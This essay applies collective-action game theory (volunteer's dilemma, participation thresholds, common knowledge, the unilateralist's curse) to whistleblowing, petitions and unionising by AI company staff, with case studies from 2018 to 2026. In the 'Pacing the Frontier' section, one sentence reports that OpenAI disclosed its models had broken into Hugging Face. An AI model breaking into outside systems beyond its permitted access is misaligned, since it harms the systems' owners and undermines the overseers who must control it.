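| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

The average number of reports is about 1.6 in every row, so adding witnesses does not produce more reports, and it makes complete silence more likely. Evaluators also gain nothing from being in a larger group, because each one expects b − c, the same as they would get by making the report themselves.

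People do not follow the formula closely. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often in larger laboratory groups, as predicted, but larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer at all. One reason may be that some people want to be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave a $10 bonus to every member of a group except one, and let any of the others give up a small sum so that this member would get the rest of a $10 bonus. Between 15 and 36 per cent of people volunteered at the first possible moment, even though somebody else might have paid if they had waited. If 15 per cent of safety staff were like this, a team of ten would have about a 20 per cent chance of including none of them, and a team of 50 would have almost no chance.

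That share fell when the cost of helping rose from $1 to $4, and losing a career costs much more. Such people also solve the problem only when one volunteer is enough, so a protest that needs hundreds of participants still has to recruit the rest.

The formula also assumes that a report costs each person the same however many others report. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) drops that assumption, because companies find it harder to retaliate against a larger group. If the benefit b is 1 and c is 0.2, the cost to each person is 0.2 for a lone whistleblower, 0.04 for each of two and 0.008 for each of three. The chance that nobody reports is then about 0.2 per cent with two witnesses, 0.1 per cent with ten and 0.04 per cent with a hundred. A report is therefore more likely in larger groups in this example, but it is less likely in larger groups if the cost to a lone whistleblower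 is close to the benefit.

The personal risk of speaking up may not fall this steeply in small groups. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had not filed a joint report, but their case shows that a company can dismiss three people in an afternoon.

Colleagues also differ in what they risk by acting. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) models a group in which people would lose different amounts by acting, and each knows only their own loss. As the group grows, everyone's expected outcome approaches that of a lone person who would lose as little as possible by acting. A large safety team is more likely than a small one to include somebody with little to lose, such as an employee who has already sold their shares and plans to leave.

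### Participation thresholds

Many people would join a protest only after others had. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Teachers without tenure are easier to dismiss, so Granovetter expected them to have higher thresholds for striking than their tenured colleagues.

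Unvested shares should have a similar effect on AI researchers. Suppose a lone protester faces a 30 per cent chance of retaliation, and this risk is divided by the number protesting, so each of two faces a 15 per cent chance and each of three faces 10 per cent. Each employee expects a benefit of $250,000 from joining.

| Unvested shares | Others who must act first | The same, if the share price doubles |
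|---|---|---|
| $0.8 million | 0 | 1 |
| $1 million | 1 | 2 |
| $2.5 million | 3 | 6 |
| $5 million | 6 | 12 |

At the original price, the employee with $0.8 million at stake would protest alone, and the one with $1 million would follow. After the price doubles, nobody in the table would protest first, even though their opinions of the company haven't changed.

Granovetter's best-known example, applied here to a safety organisation of 100 people, shows how much can depend on one person. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must protest before they will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 protests, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still protest, but nobody would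 join them.

Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. A journalist who finds one public critic at an AI company, or none, could make the same mistake. Granovetter calculated that if groups of 100 are drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, more than half will produce at most one participant. Two equally worried teams could therefore behave very differently because of who happened to join each one.

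An employee's threshold is the share of colleagues who must act before that employee joins them. The spread of these thresholds can matter as much as their average. When Granovetter modelled a group of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around 25 per cent, increasing the standard deviation slightly past about 12 raised the final number of participants from about six to nearly 100. Friendships can also change the outcome. Someone with a threshold of 50 per cent would not join if 48 of 100 colleagues had. But if 20 of those colleagues are friends, 15 of whom have joined, and the person counts each friend twice, the proportion rises to 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins.

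The outcome in the example with one replacement is unusually fragile because the example assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such small differences. If one of the people with threshold 2 joins a little early, perhaps after a bad meeting, the protest continues. A company's staff could therefore go months without protesting and then protest after a seemingly trivial event.

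### Hidden opinions and common knowledge

Whether an employee's threshold is met depends on what they can see colleagues doing, and colleagues often conceal what they think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's opinion because of social pressure. Suppose 60 people in a team of 100 privately want to delay a release, but only ten say so. The other 50 each see ten objectors and assume their silent colleagues support the release, even though they are silent and opposed to it themselves. The majority therefore looks like a minority of 10 per cent, and anyone who would object only as part of a majority keeps quiet.

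In an account of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe summarised by Parson and colleagues, some citizens were readier than others to risk speaking out, and even small demonstrations were visible. Seeing each day's crowd persuaded more people to join the next. Employees who argue in private chats do not form a crowd that others can see.

Parson and colleagues also point out that critics may have trouble finding one another. Whistleblowers suffer less when more people take part, but the first person to suggest a joint report is exposed nearly as much as someone who goes to the authorities alone. Defending a critic can also be risky, so colleagues who know the critic is right may join in the disapproval for fear that defending the person will look like agreeing.

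Employees may fail to act together even after agreeing privately. The game theorist Michael Chwe has studied the role of common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev must each approve a release, and each would refuse only if at least three of the four did. Ana and Chloe have each spoken privately to Ben and Dev, so all four know that at least three people, counting themselves, are willing to refuse. They may still not refuse, because that willingness is not common knowledge.

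Nobody refuses. Ana does not know what Chloe thinks. If Chloe were unwilling, Ben would know of only two willing people, himself and Ana, and would not risk refusing. Dev would be in the same position, so Ana cannot rely on either of them. The others cannot rely on her for the same reason. If Ana, Ben and Chloe had met in one room instead, each would still have learned the views of only two colleagues, but each would also have seen the others learn them, and all three could refuse with confidence.

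A published list of signatures creates common knowledge in a large group, as the meeting does among three people. Each signer sees the names and knows that the others see them. Parson and colleagues note that even nearly identical statements can help a group if they create common knowledge. The last hundred signatures may therefore be useful even if they add nothing to the argument. Names make a letter more credible but also riskier to sign, because managers can see whom to punish. Organisers often have to choose between a short list of names and a longer list that includes anonymous signers.

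### The most mistaken judgement

Employees may lack the courage to speak, but they may also misjudge whether disclosure would help. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. Each member wants only what is best for all and judges independently whether the action would help. The action happens if even one member overestimates its value enough, which becomes more likely as the group grows. Auctions have a similar problem, because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most.

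Suppose five evaluators know how to make a model give dangerous instructions, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each independently estimates the net benefit, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation equals the true net harm. Each then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would help. The chance that at least one does so is 58 per cent, or 82 per cent with ten evaluators.

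Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which one small group could decide alone to reveal a secret. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had kept it secret. Staff at The Progressive magazine worked it out and published it because they thought breaking nuclear secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether they were right.

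*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* proposes that people who could each act alone become less willing to do so. They could share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or vote. In the paper's five-person example, a majority vote cuts the chance of a harmful publication from 58 to 3 per cent. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that people who think the problem through would not act on their own impression alone. One person's decision to publish matters only if nobody else publishes, in which case the others have probably judged the matter differently.

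Employees can reasonably treat their colleagues' silence as evidence against a concern if those colleagues are silent because they disagree with it. In a company, colleagues may instead be silent because they are afraid, which makes their silence much weaker evidence. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that conformity, loyalty to friends and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, so a further rule of deference would mostly obstruct useful dissent.

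In the same example, fear can lead to too little disclosure instead of too much. Suppose disclosure would now do as much good as it did harm before, and each evaluator, fearing for their job, discloses only if they estimate the benefit to be at least twice that size. Each then has a 16 per cent chance of disclosing, and there is a 42 per cent chance that nobody does. When disclosure would do harm, the same fear reduces the chance that anyone discloses from 58 per cent to less than 1 per cent. A company that punishes disclosure severely therefore protects the public from some mistakes, but it also suppresses many warnings that the public needs.

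Bostrom and colleagues concede that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them, and that their principle would make matters worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. They also ask who should vote. A release also affects the public, whereas colleagues who own shares have a financial interest in the result.

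The argument for deferring to colleagues is strongest when a disclosure cannot be undone, as when someone publishes a method of attack. An official who receives a mistaken report in confidence can check it and drop it. An evaluator who doubts their own judgement therefore has more reason to hesitate before publishing than before telling a regulator.

### What could help employees act together

If hidden opinions are the problem, an anonymous count may be enough. An outside organisation could ask staff whether they think a release should wait, and publish only the number who say yes. In the team where ten people object openly, the 50 who silently agree would learn that they belong to a majority. The organisation would have to confirm that each respondent works at the company and answers only once, without keeping records that a court or a hacker could obtain. Small groups need special care,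 because a count of five out of five reveals everyone's opinion. The count also does not show how many of the 60 would take any risk to act on their opinion.

An assurance contract, a pledge that binds people only if enough others make it, deals with that risk. In the version of Granovetter's example in which only one person protests, suppose the organiser invites pledges that take effect when 50 people have signed. The 50 people with thresholds of 49 or lower can sign safely, since each will act only alongside at least 49 others. Their joint protest then brings in the person with threshold 50, who brings in the next, until all 100 have joined.

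An assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only if enough people sign, does not remove free riding. Olson considered a pledge that needs everyone, or nearly everyone, to sign. If it does not need every signature, each person can leave the signing to others and still enjoy the result. If it does, any one person can hold out for a better deal. Assurance contracts therefore suit employees who want to act but fear being alone, and do little for those who would rather leave it to others. The organiser also holds a list of potential protesters before enough people have signed to protect them. An outsider is a safer organiser than a colleague, and should destroy the list if the pledge fails.

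For a single report, a team could decide in advance who will make it. Diekmann (1993) noted that the volunteer's dilemma has stable outcomes in which one particular person acts and the others do not, but that groups usually cannot reach them without coordination. The chosen person bears the whole burden, so the others could contribute to their legal fees or take turns. *On the repeated volunteer’s dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) shows that a group that faces the dilemma repeatedly can sustain such cooperation if its members care enough about the future and would stop cooperating if anyone failed to do their part.

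Employees can spread the risk more evenly by filing as a group. Several employees can submit one report, or an intermediary can hold sealed reports and send them only when enough of them describe the same problem. With an intermediary, employees don't have to ask colleagues whether they would join, which would expose whoever asked first. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* mentions Psst, a non-profit that lawyers founded to make whistleblowing collective. Under the assumptions in the table of unvested shares, an employee with $2.5 million at stake would report as one of four but not alone.

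Requiring several reports also reduces the risk that one evaluator's mistake leads to a harmful disclosure. If the intermediary requires reports from three of the five evaluators, and fear deters none of them, a harmful disclosure has a 3 per cent chance of going ahead and a useful one has a 97 per cent chance. If it requires all five, harmful disclosures almost disappear, but only 42 per cent of useful ones go ahead, because any one evaluator can block them. These figures assume that the evaluators judge the test independently. If all five rely on the same colleague's reading of it, their reports provide little more evidence than that colleague's alone.

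Waiting for others to file reports takes time, and sometimes too few people know about a problem. An evaluator who learns of a dangerous release planned for the following week could ask the intermediary to send the report on a set date even if no one else has filed one.

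## Employee letters, petitions and unions at AI companies

Staff at AI companies have acted together several times, on very different scales. In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI signed a letter about who should run the company, within about a day. In July 2026 about one in 25 employees at the three companies with the most signers signed a petition about losing control of AI, which several of the industry's leaders had also signed. What each employee stood to lose by signing, or by refusing to sign, explains the difference better than how much was at stake overall, since the petition concerned the more serious issue.

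### OpenAI's staff against its board

OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The directors ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and their duty was to put its mission ahead of investors' profits. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a protest letter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) quotes their threat to leave for Microsoft unless the board appointed two new independent directors, reinstated Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, and then resigned. Altman returned on 22 November. Two of the directors who had removed him resigned and a third stayed, so the staff got most of what they wanted.

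Few employees have protested under conditions as favourable as those at OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had assured the staff that it had a job for everyone, so L in the decision rule was unusually small. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, Microsoft had also signalled that it would not oppose Altman's return to OpenAI. The staff could therefore use the job offer to put pressure on OpenAI's board without offending Microsoft.

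They also had a financial stake in the outcome. Thrive Capital and other investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in a sale due to end in early December. The investors had not yet paid, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

Employees usually have to consider how managers will react to a protest. At OpenAI, many managers had signed the letter themselves, including Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman. Their signatures were probably enough for most of the staff to be willing to join at once. The company was also small enough for colleagues to approach anyone whose name was missing.

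### Conviction, money or pressure

Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's next board, later stressed that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return. Many had good reasons to want it, since the company was doing well under him and the board had told them little about why it had dismissed him.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who resigned, thinks the number of signatures is misleading. In an interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said staff heard they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company. She added that some were about to make a lot of money, others loved their team, and people who had seen Altman retaliate against critics were afraid not to sign. Toner has an obvious interest in explaining away a letter that helped cost her her seat. But part of her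 account fits the behaviour of Sutskever, who signed even though he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" in a memo to the board. Fortune (2026) reported that he testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

Other employees described the threat to leave as a bluff, according to Business Insider's interviews with current and former staff, which Sohail summarises in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*. Microsoft's promise was only verbal, and one employee doubted that it would pay people for the OpenAI equity they gave up. Another did not think Altman was the best chief executive but had millions of dollars at stake. Some said colleagues had pressured them to sign. These are a few anonymous accounts among 770 employees, so they can't show how common such motives were.

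Money alone cannot explain why 97 per cent signed, because employees could free ride on others' signatures and still sell their shares if Altman returned. For an employee with $1 million of shares to sell, a signature that raised the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth only $1,000. Pressure explains the rest, because once most names were on the list, anyone missing from it stood out.

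Suppose 40 of the 770 employees were glad to see Altman go. If a fifth of them refused to sign the letter, and 2 per cent of the other employees missed it because they were ill or travelling, 23 names would be missing, which is the actual number. Eight of those 23 people would be opponents. A manager who had thought any given employee had a 5 per cent chance of opposing Altman would raise that to 35 per cent for someone who had not signed. The other 32 opponents would have signed, partly to avoid that suspicion.

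Early signers of the November 2023 letter calling for Sam Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI were probably motivated mostly by conviction and money, and late signers mostly by pressure. Seven months later, when signing meant criticising the company, only four current OpenAI employees signed the Right to Warn letter, all anonymously.

An outside review concluded that the board had not acted out of concern for product safety, although Toner and fellow director Tasha McCauley complained that OpenAI never showed the report to its staff or the public. Whatever the board's reasons, the staff's near-unanimous action strengthened the chief executive against the directors whose job was to supervise him.

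### Pacing the Frontier

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It argues that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, it asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that research, but it does not ask anyone to slow down now.

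Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the petition (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). It had 1,134 names on the day it launched (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), so later signers had little reason to worry about being first. A copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir made that evening (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, who gave only their employer.

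The petition's website does not explain how the organisers checked that signers worked where they claimed to. The organisers knew who some signers were. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred to show his pseudonym. Outsiders can check the named signers against other records but have to trust the organisers about the rest. Even if every anonymous signature were false, the petition would still have more than 860 named signers. The greater danger is that anonymous signers could be identified if the organisers kept records of who they are.

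The list had grown to 1,324 names by 2 August, when Willison wrote about it, and to 1,386 by the time Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, mentioned it in a post. Three-quarters of the growth after launch day came in the first five days. Despite plenty of publicity and famous signatories, there was no rush to sign like the one in 2023.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who searched the list for each employer on the evening of the launch and took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

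| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Wang guessed that the signers were about 8 to 10 per cent of all employees of frontier developers. With 1,386 signers, that implies roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees, far below the 26,259 that Trask counted at three companies. Using the later, longer list of signers raises Trask's estimate only from 4.2 to 5.3 per cent, so most of the disagreement is about the number of employees. Wang did not explain her guess, but she may have left out sales and office staff, or distrusted LinkedIn, where people who have left a company can still appear to work there. Trask's figure for Google also has a problem, because some of the signers work in parts of Google that have little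 to do with its AI lab, such as its cloud business. On either estimate, at least nine in ten employees did not sign.

Fear of the employer explains little of the low signing rate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and that Google had not responded. OpenAI employees who signed were agreeing with their company, yet only about one in 30 did. Some of the others presumably disagreed or never saw the petition. Many may have thought, as Olson's theory suggests, that one more name after the first thousand would change nothing. And because so few signed, those who didn't were unlikely to be asked why.

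Nearly a quarter of the signers nevertheless withheld their names. They may have worked at companies that had not endorsed the petition, or worried about how future employers would react. Wang signed by name and lost her job about two months later, though OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to speaking out.

The companies could safely agree because the petition did not ask any of them to act alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 5 if both race and 8 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it gets 2 and its rival gets 10. When both are racing, a developer that agrees to slow down alone therefore drops from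 5 to 2, whereas both rise to 8 if the government slows them down together.

The modest request also brought together people who disagreed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. thezvi judged that a stronger text would have lost signers. The drawback of this breadth is that signing does not commit anyone, including executives, to support any particular slowdown.

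John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. This may be its most important effect, since researchers who had worried in private learned in one day that hundreds of colleagues and the heads of rival laboratories worried too. Jacob Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned. The pacing tools the signers asked for are not yet in place.

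### Letters against military work

Staff have found it harder to make an employer give up business. Their best-known success was at Google in 2018, when more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and a few resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a commitment it abandoned in 2025.

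The issue returned in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its ban on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to stand together and refuse the same demands. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on 27 February. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees separately asked Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to adopt Anthropic's limits. A coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, published another letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

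An early count of the open letter found 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. When the total passed 450, almost 400 were from Google and about half of all signers had given their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Google's count had more than doubled, while OpenAI's had hardly changed. Google employs far more people, and some of them remembered that a letter had worked in 2018. The total later approached 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

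Employees of rival companies, acting in a personal capacity, then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

The letter's organisers were trying to solve a problem much like the prisoner's dilemma. If either Google or OpenAI refused the Pentagon's terms alone, the other could take the work. A joint refusal would have removed that risk, but the signers could only ask for one. Meanwhile, the government gave companies more reason not to refuse by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* notes that rival laboratories went on pursuing defence deals. At the end of April, the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and six other companies to use their AI on classified networks. Google's agreement covered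 "any lawful purpose", according to Stan (2026).

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

A week later, employees at Google DeepMind in London tried to gain more permanent influence. On 5 May 2026 they asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports. They wanted four things:

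- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military;
- the return of the abandoned commitment on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent ethics oversight body;
- a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

According to Computer Weekly, the 98 per cent vote to unionise reported in headlines was a vote of CWU members at DeepMind. This is consistent with a Google spokesperson's statement to Fortune (2026) that staff had held no vote to unionise. If 400 members had voted, for example, the 98 per cent in favour would be 39 per cent of the roughly 1,000 people whom union recognition would cover. Support among the rest is unknown.

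Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* dates the refusal to 19 May, and the union expected the talks to lead to a formal ballot within months.

A majority in a ballot would not settle the dispute over military work. Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, can order a company to recognise a union, but the order entitles the union to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the company agrees to discuss more. Google could therefore refuse to bargain over its Pentagon work. The right to refuse projects looks the most achievable of the four demands, since it concerns what an employee's own job involves and would not require Google to cancel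 a contract.

### Why researchers seldom unionise

Unions usually appeal to people who cannot get better terms alone, but AI researchers often can. If a union won a 5 per cent pay rise, a researcher on $400,000 would gain $20,000 a year, while a rival's offer might be worth millions. Such a researcher might also fear that a union would bargain for standard pay scales. People who expect to leave within a few years also have little reason to spend that time building an organisation. Hirschman made the same point when he argued that people are less likely to press for change from within when they can easily leave.

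In the United States, winning union recognition at a technology company can also take years, according to *The Perils of Delayed Conflict* (Redwine and Tan, 2026), which draws on campaigns the two took part in. Organisers had to answer every urgent complaint by asking people to win the union first, even at Twitter, where they knew Elon Musk was about to take over. Unions usually collect dues only after agreeing a contract with the employer, so they prefer legal procedure to riskier confrontation. The contract then typically bans strikes for its term of three or four years. This process would give little help to a safety researcher who objects to next week's release.

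Redwine and Tan, who write as committed organisers, want workers to start with small confrontations that build confidence. They concede that recognition and contracts can protect workers and help an organisation survive. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, has tried something between these two approaches. It accepts members from across the company and campaigns without first seeking recognition for all of them.

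### What American labour law protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union, and employers may not dismiss them for doing so. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied this to seven non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

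The US National Labor Relations Act does not protect supervisors, and courts have also excluded managers who make company policy. A junior evaluator who signs a letter may therefore have protection that the head of evaluation lacks. An employee whose approval is required for a release might count as a manager, so the safety staff with the most influence may have the weakest claim to protection.

Another limit, which matters more to safety researchers, is that the law protects employees only when they act in their own interests as employees. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that this can include appeals to legislators if the connection to those interests is not too remote. A warning that a model endangers the public may fail that test. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, found that nursing home staff who had complained to a state hotline about excessive heat were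 not protected, because they had acted for the residents rather than for themselves.

A safety team would therefore have a stronger claim if its letter also concerned its own work. A letter saying only that "four days of testing is too few to protect the public" might fall outside section 7. It would have a better chance if it demanded longer tests because evaluators have been working through the night, and a promise not to punish those who report bad results. Even then, the signers could lose protection by revealing secrets or by attacking the company's products without mentioning their own working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station dismiss technicians for leaflets that criticised its programmes and did not mention their labour dispute.

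An employee who wins such a case can get their job back with lost pay, but the Board generally cannot fine the employer. California also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and that law may cover a petition to the government like *Pacing the Frontier* better than section 7 does.

### When collective action works

| Case | Demand | Cost to signers | Management's stance | Result |
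|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | Google should leave a Pentagon project | Some risk | Initially defended the project | Google did not renew the contract, but dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI letter, 2023 | Reinstate Altman, replace the board | Low, and probably higher for refusing to sign | Executives in favour, board against | Altman returned within five days |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse the Pentagon's terms | Some risk, and about half signed anonymously at first | Google agreed to military terms, and other rivals pursued deals | Demand not met |
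| DeepMind union drive, 2026 | Limits on military work, a right to refuse it | Some risk, though the law protects union members | Refused voluntary recognition | Talks through Acas |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | American support for tools to pace AI | Very low | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | Two companies publicly committed to the idea, tools not yet in place |

The results are easier to explain by what each company stood to lose by agreeing or refusing than by the number of signatures. The Maven letter succeeded with signatures from about 4 per cent of Alphabet's staff at the time, a similar share to that which signed *Pacing the Frontier* at the three largest employers. Maven was a small contract, and Google was competing hard for researchers who might have objected to it. If OpenAI's board had refused, it would have had almost no company left to govern. In 2026, companies that agreed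 could have lost government work and been treated as Anthropic had been, while few signers had said they would leave.

Suppose a military contract is worth $200 million to a company and each researcher who leaves costs it $5 million to replace. If 900 researchers sign a letter and the company expects 2 per cent of them to resign, its expected loss is $90 million and it keeps the contract. If 50 researchers convince it that they will all leave, its expected loss is $250 million and it should give up the contract. A small group with a believable plan to leave can therefore have more influence than a much larger group of sympathisers.

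Five well-known cases from different years cannot prove this. Managers may also have settled many disputes after a few employees went to see them, without journalists hearing about it.

Safety teams have trouble using threats to resign as leverage, because a manager who wants to launch a model quickly may not mind losing the people who object to it. The manager has more reason to keep the engineers who train the models. Several pretraining staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and a safety team that wants its employer to accept a costly demand probably needs people like them to threaten to leave too.
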